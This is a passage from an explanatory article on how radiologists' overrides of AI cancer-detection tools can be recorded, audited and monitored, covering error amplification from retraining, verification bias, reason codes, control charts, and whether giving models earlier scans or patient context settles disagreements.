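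That is still slightly better than the old AI, which flagged 48, and the new model would raise far fewer false alarms, so retraining on overrides can improve the AI. But the new model would miss the same ten cancers as the radiologists, including the four that the old one had flagged. It could no longer alert radiologists to tumours they had missed, which is much of the reason for having a second opinion.

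The labels are even less trustworthy if the AI has influenced them. If a radiologist overlooks a cancer because the AI did not mark it, as some readers in the Nottingham experiment seem to have done, the woman is recorded as healthy in the next training set.

When a model's mistakes corrupt the labels used to train its next version, that version learns those mistakes. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) call this process error amplification in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They simulated it with intensive-care records and a model that predicted death within 48 hours. They recorded every false alarm as a death, as if doctors had withdrawn treatment on the AI's advice, and retrained the model each year on the corrupted records.

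Accuracy declined over the years, and it declined faster when the model started with more false alarms. When 20% of the survivors triggered a false alarm at the start, large neural networks deteriorated much more than a simple statistical model because they could memorise the false labels. A deteriorating model can appear stable or improving when it is measured against the corrupted records. A silent trial, in which doctors do not see the AI's output, cannot reveal the problem either, because the AI cannot influence the labels.

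The simulation used tables of numbers rather than images, and mostly assumed that doctors always follow the AI, which radiologists don't. In one variation, people corrected half of the AI's errors at random, and the model deteriorated less than one that started with half as many errors but was never corrected. Overrides can therefore slow the deterioration, provided the radiologists are right.

Cleaning the data afterwards is difficult. Adam and colleagues tried three methods for finding the corrupted labels, and on a set of credit records none did better than chance. They recommend asking doctors for their opinion on a random selection of patients before and after they see the prediction, and leaving out cases where the prediction proves unreliable. PRAIM's delayed alerts came close to this, but its "normal" tags were visible from the start.

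Better overall accuracy does not guarantee that the labels are sound. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), researchers repeatedly retrained an image classifier on a growing dataset, with the model itself labelling 50% or 80% of the new images. After 90 rounds, the larger dataset had raised the model's accuracy by about 2%, but its tendency to label too many images as dogs had also grown. A cancer detector could likewise improve on common findings while getting worse at a rare type of tumour.

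Developers could avoid the unverified labels by training only on women who had a biopsy or other definitive test, but this would also introduce verification bias. Among women without an AI flag in the invented example, 6% of those recalled had cancer, compared with 0.06% of those not recalled, because radiologists had chosen whom to recall for reasons such as a lump. A model trained only on tested women would therefore assign a substantial cancer risk to an unremarkable mammogram.

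Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this effect in heart patients. They trained three models to predict which patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed, using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The training data came only from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive artery test. The models did well on such patients, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77, but they were worse than chance at predicting heart attacks, deaths and similar events within 30 days among untested patients, with AUCs of 0.38 to 0.48.

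Patients with a normal ECG were usually sent for the invasive test only if they had another warning sign, such as worrying symptoms or an abnormal blood test. Many of them were ill, so the models learned to treat normal-looking ECGs as dangerous. The outcome was different in the untested group, which could explain part of the drop. But models trained on types of heart attack that do show on an ECG still reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 in that group, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an ECG, scored 0.31.

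Schubert and colleagues conclude that developers should train a model on conditions that its input can reveal and evaluate it on the patients it will serve, including those whom doctors did not test. For mammography, that would mean separating cancers visible on the image from those radiologists found because of a symptom. Experts would have to make that distinction case by case, so it would again rest on their opinion.

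## How can override records be used to evaluate a model?

A hospital can use overrides to choose which cases to check, although an override does not prove that the AI was wrong. To learn from those cases, the hospital needs to know what the radiologist saw at the time. It also needs reviewers who can judge the images without knowing which answer came from the radiologist and which came from the AI. It has to check some cases in which the radiologist and the AI agreed as well, because both may have made the same mistake.

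### What each record needs

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, score and threshold | A new version or threshold changes which examinations the AI flags |
| What the software displayed, and when | A radiologist cannot override a flag that never appeared |
| The radiologist's reading before and after seeing the AI's result | The difference shows whether the radiologist changed their mind |
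| The final decision and who made it | A consensus panel may reverse a reader's decision |
| A reason code | Developers need to know whether the AI lacked a fact or misread the image |
| The context available, and what the radiologist opened | Reviewers can compare it with the stated reason |
| The later outcome | A biopsy or follow-up can show who was right |

Some of these items are easy to overlook. One of the seven practitioners whom Lu, Chang and colleagues (2021) interviewed in Boston for *Deploying clinical machine learning?* wanted to be able to check a model's results by model version and prediction time. Lu and colleagues also warn that there is no standard way to report that an AI result is missing. If a database stores missing results as negative ones, a network failure will look like a series of cancers that the AI missed.

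The radiologist's reading before seeing the AI's result takes the most work to collect, since it can mean reading an examination twice. A hospital could ask for it in a random sample of cases, as Adam and colleagues recommend. In PRAIM, delayed alerts provided this reading without extra work.

### A proposal for reason codes

In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), radiologists said they wanted to mark AI results as right or wrong, show where the error was and add a short comment. But a developer cannot tell from "wrong" alone whether the model needs more training or an extra input.

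The codes below would help separate the two. They are a proposal that nobody has tested. They combine the reasons reviewers gave in Aberdeen with factors from the other studies of breast, lung, brain and prostate imaging.

| Code | When to use it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| STABLE | The finding has not changed since an earlier scan | Context |
| CHANGED | The finding is new or has grown since an earlier scan | Context |
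| TREATED | Surgery, radiotherapy or another treatment explains the finding | Context |
| TESTED | An earlier biopsy or assessment explains the finding | Context |
| SYMPTOM | The patient has a lump or another symptom | Context |
| OTHER TEST | An ultrasound, blood test or similar result changes the risk | Context |
| BENIGN | The finding looks harmless on the current image | Image |
| SUSPICIOUS | The finding looks suspicious, but the AI did not flag it | Image |
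| NOTHING | There is no lesion where the AI put its mark | Image |
| QUALITY | The image is too poor or of the wrong kind for the AI | Technical |
| OTHER | None of the above (add a comment) | Unknown |

A radiologist would choose one main code for the override and could add another. The stated reason may not be the real one, so the software should also log whether the radiologist opened an earlier scan, and whether they did so before or after the flag appeared. A STABLE code would need checking if the radiologist never opened an earlier scan.

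*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, the study of blood clots in the lung, covered 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists and used the AI vendor's data on how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert. Radiologists who did so for about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of the AI's positive results. Agreement was 81% both among those who did so for 8% of alerts and among those who did so for 45%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group bypassed the AI while the 45% group checked it closely. If so, two radiologists can have the same override rate for opposite reasons.

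### Will radiologists fill in the form?

Published completion rates for AI feedback forms are hard to find. The nearest figure comes from *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, a 2013 pilot study in which radiologists completed 1,705 of 2,241 assigned reviews of their colleagues' reports (76%). Individual rates ranged from 26% to 100%. Completion could be higher for reason codes, which take less time than reviewing a colleague's work, but radiologists would have to enter them far more often.

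Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said it was difficult to get colleagues to record AI errors consistently because it adds to their workload. Their most common method was to compare AI results with reports by hand afterwards. The study cites a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not check the AI's accuracy against the radiologist's diagnosis.

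Some radiologists also worry that a recorded disagreement with AI could be used against them. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that some audience members raised this fear at the European Congress of Radiology, during a discussion of a pilot project that would let radiologists reject an AI result in their usual image viewer. Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist and consultant, estimated that users see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of reports, though very few such cases are published.

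Missing forms can distort the results if radiologists are less likely to report some kinds of override. Suppose 300 of 400 overrides are based on context and 100 on the image. Radiologists complete the form for half of the context cases, because the reasons seem too obvious to explain, and for 80% of the image cases, because those cases annoy them. Context would then account for 65% of the forms (150 of 230) instead of the true 75%. A hospital might learn more by asking for a reason after a random quarter of overrides and making sure radiologists always give one.

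Software can record some decisions without requiring radiologists to fill in a form. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026) describes a small trial of software that suggests text for reports. According to the software's logs, three radiologists accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of the suggestions. Such logs are complete, but they do not include reasons, and a radiologist may reject a sentence only because of its wording.

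### Finding disagreements in written reports

Hospitals can also use language models to find disagreements between radiologists and an AI tool in the radiologists' routine reports. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, tried this with 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals. A commercial AI tool had checked the scans for bleeding inside the skull. Nine language models then classified each report's conclusion by whether the radiologist had found bleeding. The radiologists had access to the AI's results, so some of the disagreements were probably real overrides.

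Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports, including all those where the language models' majority verdict differed from the AI tool's result. They found 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. For example, one conclusion was only "no change". Someone with the earlier report would understand this, but a program that reads only the conclusion cannot determine whether there was bleeding. Reports that rely on earlier scans may therefore be the hardest to use, although they matter most for studying context.

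The choice of language model also affected how good the AI tool appeared. Flanders and colleagues measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.52 when GPT-4o alone read the reports and 0.57 when all nine models voted, although the AI tool's results were the same. Some models misclassified bleeding in the scalp as bleeding inside the skull.

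Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) had better results in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, a study of 332,809 head CT scans. According to Flanders and colleagues, a manual check of 200 of those scans found that the language model had missed one bleed and that no reports were ambiguous. But those 200 were a random selection of scans the AI had flagged, while Flanders and colleagues mainly checked disagreements, which are likely to include more unclear reports.

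When a language model searches radiologists' reports for disagreements with the AI, even a low error rate can matter, because most examinations contain no disagreement. Suppose radiologists disagree with the AI in 200 of 10,000 examinations, and the language model misclassifies 1% of the reports in each group. It would find 198 of the real disagreements and add 98 false ones, so about a third of the cases it flagged would be errors. Someone has to check the flagged reports before counting them as overrides.

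A language model's uncertainty about its answer could help select reports for that check. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez and Sankaran, 2026) tested this on reports of heart scans. Uncertainty helped identify reports that the model had misread, but not patients whose scan result differed from a later invasive test, so it cannot replace follow-up.

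### The Assess-AI registry

The American College of Radiology (2024) announced Assess-AI, a registry that compares AI results with radiologists' reports across many hospitals. Language models extract a label from each anonymised report. The College calls this a "surrogate" label because it stands in for the true diagnosis. According to the *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025), hospitals receive monthly agreement rates for each AI product. If disagreements increase, a hospital can match the anonymised cases to its own patient records and look for the cause.

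The registry does not yet seem to cover tumour classification. The American College of Radiology (2026) lists uses such as detecting bleeding in the skull, blood clots and fractures, and assessing breast density. The 2025 user guide also mentions lung nodules on CT.

An overall agreement rate can hide a large change in overrides. Suppose an AI flags 5% of examinations, and radiologists reject 16% of the flags and 3% of the negative results. Overall agreement is then 96.4%. If radiologists start to reject 32% of the flags, overall agreement falls only to 95.6%, because most examinations are negative and radiologists accept nearly all of those results. Hospitals that want to study overrides need separate override rates for positive and negative AI results.

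### Sorting the overrides

A hospital with usable records can group the overrides by reason and compare each patient group's share of the overrides with its share of all examinations. In an invented example, the AI flags 600 of 10,000 mammography examinations, and radiologists dismiss 400 of the flags.

| | All examinations | AI flags | Dismissed flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 400 |
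| Women with past breast surgery | 600 (6%) | 90 (15%) | 80 (20%) |
| Women with an earlier mammogram | 8,000 (80%) | 480 (80%) | 340 (85%) |

Women with past surgery make up 6% of examinations but 20% of overrides. Most of that difference arises because the AI flags 15% of these women and about 5% of the others. Radiologists then dismiss 89% of the flags on women with past surgery, compared with 63% of the flags on other women.

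A woman's surgery may have nothing to do with the flag, so the reason codes help show how often it led to an override. If radiologists chose TREATED for only 45 of the 80 dismissed flags, the surgery would explain about half of those overrides. STABLE will often be the most common code simply because most women have an earlier mammogram, so its share of all overrides depends partly on how many women are attending for the first time.

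### A blinded review in two stages

The next step is to find out which overrides were justified. A panel of radiologists could review a random sample of, say, 100 dismissed flags, 50 accepted flags and 50 examinations without a flag. Including agreements keeps the reviewers from assuming that every case is a dispute. Each image would have the same plain circle around the spot in question, whether the AI or a radiologist had marked it.

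The panel would judge each case from the current images alone and record its answer. It would then receive the earlier scans, symptoms and medical history, and judge the case again. For a dismissed AI flag, the four possible results suggest different explanations:

| Images only | With context | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Harmless | Context justified the override |
| Harmless | Harmless | The AI misread the image |
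| Suspicious | Suspicious | The radiologist may have been wrong |
| Harmless | Suspicious | The radiologist may have missed a warning in the context |

Some reviewers will change their minds on a second look even if they learn nothing new. The hospital can measure this by showing reviewers a random sample of the cases again without added context. If 28 of 50 ratings change with context and 8 of 50 change without it, the context accounts for about 40 percentage points of change, not 56.

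Blinding matters because reviewers may side with their colleagues. In the lung nodule study by Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues, the reviewer could see both answers and almost always sided with the original report. This bias could be the reason, though the AI may simply have been wrong that often.

The panel's answer is still an opinion, so the hospital should link each case to biopsies and later cancers, and weight the sampled cases to represent all examinations. It can then report the AI's accuracy separately for groups such as women with past surgery. Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) planned similar detail for a study of 52,719 head CT reports, with labels for the type, location, age and size of each bleed. For tumours, small numbers can make the estimates imprecise. If a group includes only 10 cancers and the AI finds 8, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44%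 to 97%.

### Mosaic's company study

In a press release of November 2026, the American company Mosaic Clinical Technologies reported on its study of AI models that draft radiology reports. The results have not been independently reviewed. The company ran the models on 237,905 CT and X-ray examinations that radiologists had already read without AI, so the study measured discordance, not overrides. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random subset of the cases in which the AI draft, the original report or both had flagged something, without knowing where each finding came from.

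Mosaic reports that the models identified additional findings for all 50 conditions Mosaic tested, with an average "enhanced detection rate" of about 40%. The rate was 57.5% for lung nodules or masses on chest X-rays and 50.4% for pancreatic masses on CT. The release does not give the denominator, but it is probably the number of findings in the original reports, since the highest rate was 109.6%.

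The release gives no matching figure for findings that the radiologists reported and the AI missed, and it omits how many of the AI's extra findings the panels rejected. According to the release, 91.2% of the AI's chest X-ray drafts were free of errors, compared with 83.0% of the original reports. But the panels did not review cases in which neither source had flagged anything, so the study cannot count what both had missed.

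The study also does not show how much context helped. Mosaic says its models use earlier examinations and clinical information, but the release does not compare their results with and without these inputs.

Data on actual overrides may already exist. By 22 October 2026, the models had drafted nearly 8 million reports for radiologists to check. Mosaic says it monitors how often radiologists keep or change the AI's findings, but the release does not give that rate.

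### Turning failures into a test set

When a biopsy, follow-up or the panel confirms that the AI was wrong, the hospital can add the case to a fixed test set and run each new version of the model on that set. For example, testing the new version on scars that the old one mistook for cancer would show whether it still makes that mistake.

The test cases, and any other scans of the same patients, must stay out of the training data. Otherwise the model may get a case right by recognising the patient's breast, without having learned to interpret scars. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists at the Mayo Clinic correct the output of three AI tools that outline structures on scans, and how the team keeps the corrections for developing future models. That is a good use of failures, but a case used for training can no longer provide a fair test.

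A test set made only of confirmed failures is a poor measure of overall accuracy. The old model scores 0% on it by definition, so almost any new model will look better. Even random guessing between "suspicious" and "normal" would get about half the cases right.

Suppose the old model classifies 9,436 of 10,000 examinations correctly (94.4%). A new version fixes half of the 564 errors but gets 6% of the previously correct cases wrong. Accuracy rises from 0% to 50% on the failure set but falls to 91.5% across all examinations, because the new version corrects 282 errors and makes about 566 new ones.

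A test set of all overrides, confirmed or not, would also be misleading, because it would include cases in which the AI was right and the radiologist wrong, and leave out every AI error that the radiologist accepted. The hospital therefore needs a random sample of all examinations alongside the failure set. Lu and colleagues also suggest running the old and new versions of the model side by side for a while and alerting users when their results differ substantially.

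A fixed test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers try 20 versions and choose the one with the best score, that version may have scored best by chance on those particular cases. Developers should set some failures aside, unused, until they have chosen a version.

### Watching the override rate with a control chart

A control chart plots a rate over time between limits that show how much it normally varies by chance. Suppose radiologists see 200 AI flags a month and usually reject 60%. The standard error, a measure of chance variation, is:

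√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

A common choice is to set the limits three standard errors above and below the usual rate. Narrower limits detect changes sooner but cause more false alarms:

| | Three standard errors | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | 49.6% to 70.4% | 53.1% to 66.9% |
| Months with a false alarm | 0.3% | 5% |
| Chance of an alarm in a month if the true rate rises to 66% | 10% | 41% |
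| Chance of an alarm in a month if the true rate rises to 75% | 94% | Over 99% |

With the wider limits, a single chart would raise a false alarm about once in 27 years, but it would take about ten months on average to detect a rise to 66%. With the narrower limits, it would detect the rise in two to three months on average, but it would raise a false alarm about every 20 months. A hospital using the narrower limits on 20 charts, for different scanners or groups of patients, would get about one false alarm a month.

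These figures assume that the rate varies from month to month only by chance. In the blood clot study, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results while others accepted nearly all of them. A change in the staff rota could therefore push the rate outside the limits even if the AI and the patients stayed the same.

Radiologists' habits also change as they get used to the software. In the same study, they rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. For a hospital with 200 flags a month, alarm limits based on the first-year rate would be 20% and 40%, so the later rate would have set off an alarm almost every month. The researchers could not tell whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had become too trusting.

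An alarm can also come from a user's misunderstanding. At Mayo, some AI tools have buttons that let radiologists accept the output, reject it or send it for correction, and the team charts how often radiologists use them. One week, use of the buttons jumped for a body composition tool. A new user who wanted the results of a kidney stone tool had mistakenly been clicking on the body composition results as well.

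Harvey suggested that if every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI is probably at fault, but if only one does, the problem may lie with that radiologist. This is a reasonable place to start, but that radiologist may be the one who sees most of the surgical patients, so the department should compare radiologists on similar cases before drawing a conclusion.

Assess-AI's user guide describes the limits in its reports as a 95% confidence interval for the national agreement rate. This interval shows how precise the estimate of the national average is, not how much a single hospital's rate varies by chance. If the national rate were 95% across a million examinations, the interval would run from 94.96% to 95.04%. A hospital with 400 examinations a month and the same underlying rate would fall outside it about nine months in ten.

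### Legal duties to monitor AI

Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025) note in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* that the EU AI Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation both require human oversight and post-market surveillance, which means monitoring a product after it reaches the market. The AI Act's duties take effect in stages. In the United States, monitoring real-world performance is part of the Food and Drug Administration's "total product life cycle" approach to medical software. Stogiannos and colleagues also note that vendors do not always carry out the monitoring that experts recommend.

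A model updated with override data may behave differently from the version that regulators assessed. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* mentions international work on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make to a model and how it will test them. The manufacturer could test each new version on a fixed set of confirmed failures and a random sample of ordinary cases.

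Manufacturers are responsible for post-market surveillance, but the overrides happen in hospitals. Harvey argued that vendors of high-risk devices should let radiologists report problems from within their normal software, since few busy radiologists will search the documentation for an email address. The American College of Radiology's 2026 guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends that hospitals keep a list of all AI tools and their versions, test each tool locally before use, and decide in advance when to stop using it.

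## Does giving the AI the missing context settle the disagreements?

Comparing each mammogram with earlier ones probably removes some of the AI's false alarms, but the evidence does not yet show how many disagreements with radiologists this would settle. The UCLA researchers who catalogued Transpara's false alarms, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), said it was critical for future versions to use earlier examinations to judge whether a finding is stable. Several products now use earlier examinations in this way.

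### Rerunning the disputed cases

The direct test is to give the model the missing context and rerun it on the examinations where it disagreed with the radiologists. If a radiologist dismissed a flag because the spot was already visible on an earlier scan, the model should stop flagging it once it receives that scan.

A fall in disagreements does not by itself show that the missing context settled them, because any change that makes the software flag fewer women would also reduce disagreements. The invented results below continue the example of 10,000 examinations with 600 AI flags. The same model runs first without earlier mammograms and then with them.

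| What the radiologist did | Flags without earlier scans | Flags that remain with them |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, finding unchanged | 240 | 90 |
| Dismissed, looked harmless on the current image | 160 | 136 |
| Recalled, cancer found | 44 | 42 |
| Recalled, no cancer | 156 | 130 |

Given the earlier scans, the model drops 150 of the 240 flags on unchanged findings (63%). But it also drops 15% of the flags that radiologists dismissed because of how the image looked, where an earlier scan should matter less. If the model would have dropped 15% of the first group without the earlier scans, the scans settled about 114 of the 240 disagreements.

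The model also stops flagging two cancers. The radiologists had agreed with those flags, so rerunning only the disputed cases would miss the change. The hospital also needs to rerun examinations the model had not flagged, because adding the earlier scans may produce new flags.

Small test sets can hide such losses. Timberg, Hellgren and colleagues at Lund University assembled 200 cases to study how earlier images affect screening with tomosynthesis (*Investigating the effect of adding comparisons with prior mammograms*, 2025). The set included 120 false positives but only 30 cancers. If a model lost 5% of cancers after receiving extra context, a set with 30 cancers would show no loss about one time in five.

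### What earlier mammograms do for radiologists

Radiologists seem to use earlier mammograms mainly to clear women. Diagnostic Imaging's *How Does Access to Previous Mammography Exams Impact Current Mammography Interpretation* describes a study in which access to them raised specificity by nearly 15% without a significant effect on sensitivity. (The article's sub-heading attributes the rise to sensitivity, apparently by mistake.)

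A single earlier scan may bring most of the benefit. In an older study of 46,288 mammograms, covered in AuntMinnie's *Comparing priors decreases mammography recalls*, radiologists recalled 16.6% of women when they had no earlier examination to compare, 7.8% with one and 6.3% with two or more. Women without earlier scans differ in other ways, such as age, so the scans may not explain the whole drop.

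Google's image-only system compared well with the human readers when the readers also had no earlier mammograms. Kelly and colleagues found that it would have detected 8.8% more cancers than the readers on women's first screens, while recalling fewer women.

### Models that compare scans

DeepHealth's Saige-Dx, which marks suspicious spots on tomosynthesis, has come closest to the rerun test. In June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a version that can process earlier scans. According to the company's summary in FDA (2026), the software uses them to remove boxes around false positives and to highlight a box when it finds a matching spot on the earlier scan.

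DeepHealth ran the software on 684 patients, with and without their earlier scans, to show that using the earlier scans did not lower AUC, sensitivity or specificity by more than a set margin (non-inferiority). The software passed, but the summary gives neither the results nor the margin. The test offers some reassurance about new errors, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the earlier scans removed. It also didn't compare the software's output with radiologists' decisions.

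ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara® Temporal Comparison* describes an addition to Transpara that tracks findings across up to three mammograms taken between 9 months and 6.5 years earlier. The company, which makes Transpara, claims 37% fewer false positives at a sensitivity of 71%, and an increase of up to 8% in the sensitivity of its intermediate and elevated risk scores. These figures come from internal analysis and a conference presentation in 2025, and the company does not say how many women they cover.

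In the larger UCLA study by Iris Chen and colleagues, the AI's recall rate on digital mammograms was 14.0% at the stricter threshold, compared with 7.2% for radiologists. If the 37% held there too, the AI's rate would fall to about 9%, which would explain roughly three quarters of the gap.

Other products accept earlier scans, but their published results do not isolate the effect:

- ProFound Detection 4.0 can add one earlier examination to its analysis. AuntMinnie's *iCAD secures FDA clearance for ProFound Detection 4.0* reports the company's claim of a 22% improvement in detecting some of the hardest cancers, but the comparison is with the previous version of the software, which may differ in other ways.
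- MammoScreen 3 also takes earlier examinations as input. A regulatory summary reproduced by Innolitics describes a test in which 23 radiologists read 240 mammograms. Their AUC rose from 0.797 without the AI to 0.871 with it, and their sensitivity from 70.6% to 79.3%. There was no comparison with the same AI deprived of earlier scans.

Some of these tools can use earlier scans to correct false alarms but not missed cancers. DenseBreast-info, an education site on breast density, notes that AI tools compare a finding with earlier scans only if it already looks suspicious on the current one. Such a comparison can remove a false alarm about an old scar. It would not help the 78-year-old Korean woman whose cancer was a new or changed patch that the Lunit software scored at 0.08%, because a score that low would not trigger a comparison with her earlier mammogram.

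### Models that read the whole series

A network can avoid this limit by processing all the scans together. *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms* (2025) describes one that takes the current mammogram and up to four earlier ones. One part of the network turns each examination into a list of numbers, and a second part combines the lists in chronological order. Current and earlier mammograms together predicted cancer better than the current one alone, while earlier mammograms alone did worse. LongiMam estimates cancer risk, so the result does not show whether it would drop a particular false alarm.

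A simpler method is to run an image-only model separately on each scan and compare the scores. Constance Lehman and colleagues did this with 158,807 mammograms from 54,014 women, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). HealthDay (2026) reports that the risk scores rose over time in women who developed cancer and stayed stable in the others. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a similar pattern with the Lunit software. Between two screening rounds, the average score rose from 15.4 to 73.9 in 451 women who developed cancer and fell from 6.7 to 6.4 in women who did not.

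These averages are weak evidence about disputed flags because most women without cancer have low scores both times. The useful cases would be women who score high both times because of the same harmless scar. A score for the whole examination also cannot show whether the same spot caused it both times.

### Would radiologists override the AI less often?

None of these studies measured override rates before and after the model received the extra input. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues recorded why reviewers dismissed 1,290 of 1,345 AI flags. For about 691 of them, the reason was that nothing notable had changed. As a rough upper estimate, a new version of the AI with access to earlier mammograms would remove all 691 of those flags and no others.

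| | Actual result | With the 691 flags removed |
|---|---|---|
| Flags reviewed | 1,345 | 654 |
| Flags dismissed | 1,290 | 599 |
| Override rate | 96% | 92% |
| Dismissed flags per 1,000 women screened | 118 | 55 |

The override rate would barely change, even though the reviewers would have half as many flags to check, because a removed flag drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. A before-and-after study should therefore report dismissed flags per 1,000 women as well as the rate, and follow up the women whose flags disappeared.

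### Adding symptoms and medical history

There is less evidence on symptoms, operations and other parts of the patient record. *Topological Conditioning for Mammography Models via a Stable Wavelet-Persistence Vectorization* (2025) describes an early experiment by Kooi and colleagues with about 45,000 images. Specificity improved when they added the lesion's location, the symmetry of the breasts and patient data. The first two come from the images, so the patient data may explain only part of the improvement.

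ScreenPoint Medical also reported that combining Transpara's score with clinical risk factors improved long-term risk prediction, according to AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint highlights Transpara clinical results at EUSOBI*. Neither result shows what happens to a disputed flag, nor does Mosaic's study of its report-drafting models.

A fact such as a lump can enter a model as a number, 1 for yes and 0 for no, alongside the numbers that describe the image. The simplest version adjusts the finished score:

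log(final odds) = log(odds from the image) + log(factor for the lump)

In the earlier illustration, a faint shadow in ordinary screening meant a 3% chance of cancer, and a lump multiplied the odds by about 18. Including the lump in the formula raises the estimate to about 36%, which could turn an unflagged examination into a flagged one.

But adding the two terms assumes that the lump and the image are separate pieces of evidence. A tumour large enough to feel is often easier to see, so the formula may count the same evidence twice. A network trained on both inputs can learn to allow for the overlap, given enough examples.

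A language model first turns referral letters and other free text into a list of numbers, which the classifier combines with the numbers from the image.

### Errors that the new information can cause

Many records are incomplete, and the harm depends on which fact is missing. If an operation is missing, the model still flags the scar, and a radiologist can dismiss it. But if nobody recorded a lump, the model may treat the empty field as "no lump" and lower the woman's score. A wrong entry about an operation can do more harm than a missing one, because if it names the wrong breast, the model could dismiss a real tumour there as a scar.

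A model may also learn to rely on the referral letter. If most women whose letters mention suspected cancer do have it, the model can perform well in training without using the image much. Developers could check for this by swapping letters between patients and seeing whether the scores follow the letter or the mammogram.

Such a model would probably agree with radiologists more often, because both would read the same letters. The hospital would see fewer overrides but lose the independent opinion that might have caught a mistake in the letter.

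A history of benign findings creates the opposite danger, a bias towards dismissal. If a model's inputs include whether a finding has been stable, verification bias in the training data may lead it to underestimate the risk of stable findings.

Access to surgical records could lead an AI to dismiss real cancers in women who have had breast surgery. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 24,427 screening mammograms after an American institution had introduced Transpara. At the intermediate threshold, the AI's sensitivity was 90.5% in women with past breast surgery and 92.1% in women with neither surgery nor a biopsy clip, a small marker left in the breast after a biopsy. The confidence interval for the surgery group (71.1% to 97.3%) corresponds to detecting 19 of 21 cancers. If a model with access to surgical records dismissed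 three of those 19, its sensitivity would fall to 76%.

### Letting the AI withhold judgement

The AI could leave uncertain cases to radiologists instead of receiving more information. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested this on 41,469 past screening examinations of 15,522 women (RSNA, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, 2025). They set the thresholds on half of the data and tested the strategy on the other half.

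For each examination, the AI produced a probability of cancer and a measure of its uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination.

| | Hybrid reading | Double reading by radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 61.9% | 100% |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

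The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, entropy is:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The measure is 1 when p is 50%, 0.47 when p is 10% or 90%, and close to 0 when p is near 0% or 100%. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on examinations it classed as certain and 0.87 on the others, so the measure separated easier cases from harder ones.

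The strategy would have missed one cancer that screening had found. Two radiologists had disagreed about calcifications in a 52-year-old woman, who was recalled after arbitration and diagnosed with ductal carcinoma in situ. The AI gave her a low score with an entropy of 0.57, which counted as certain.

Hybrid reading avoids many disagreements by having the AI read some examinations without a radiologist. Nobody could override the AI in the 38% of examinations it read alone, and it would have made 19% of the recall decisions on its own. Radiologists decided the rest. The researchers applied the strategy to old examinations, so it changed no woman's care and produced no real overrides.

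The AI's uncertainty also seems to reflect how hard an image is to read, not whether a radiologist has extra information. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. The AI was more likely to be uncertain about examinations of younger women with dense breasts.

Another approach is to advise radiologists on when to trust the AI. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes work that Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented at RSNA's conference in December 2026. Their software sorts AI results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain results, for which it suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement.

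| | Without AI | Standard AI | AI with reliability advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of negative decisions that are correct. The article's summary gives the highest sensitivity as 93%. Specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly from their values without AI. A third of the women whom readers cleared without AI had cancer, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. Bahl called for larger studies in more varied screening populations.

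### Why a model can be confident and wrong

An image-only model must assign the same certainty to two women with identical mammograms, even if only one of them has a lump. For example, the 40-year-old Korean woman had a lump but a score of 0.28%. Treated as a probability, that score has an entropy of 0.03, far below the 0.57 that counted as certain in the Dutch study.

Sometimes the model will be uncertain because the image is ambiguous. If half of the training images with a certain pattern of converging lines showed scars and half showed cancers, a well-calibrated model would give new images with that pattern about a 50% chance of cancer and pass them to a radiologist. But if the developers had left out women with past surgery, nearly all the training images with that pattern might have shown cancer. The model would then give a scar a high probability of being malignant.

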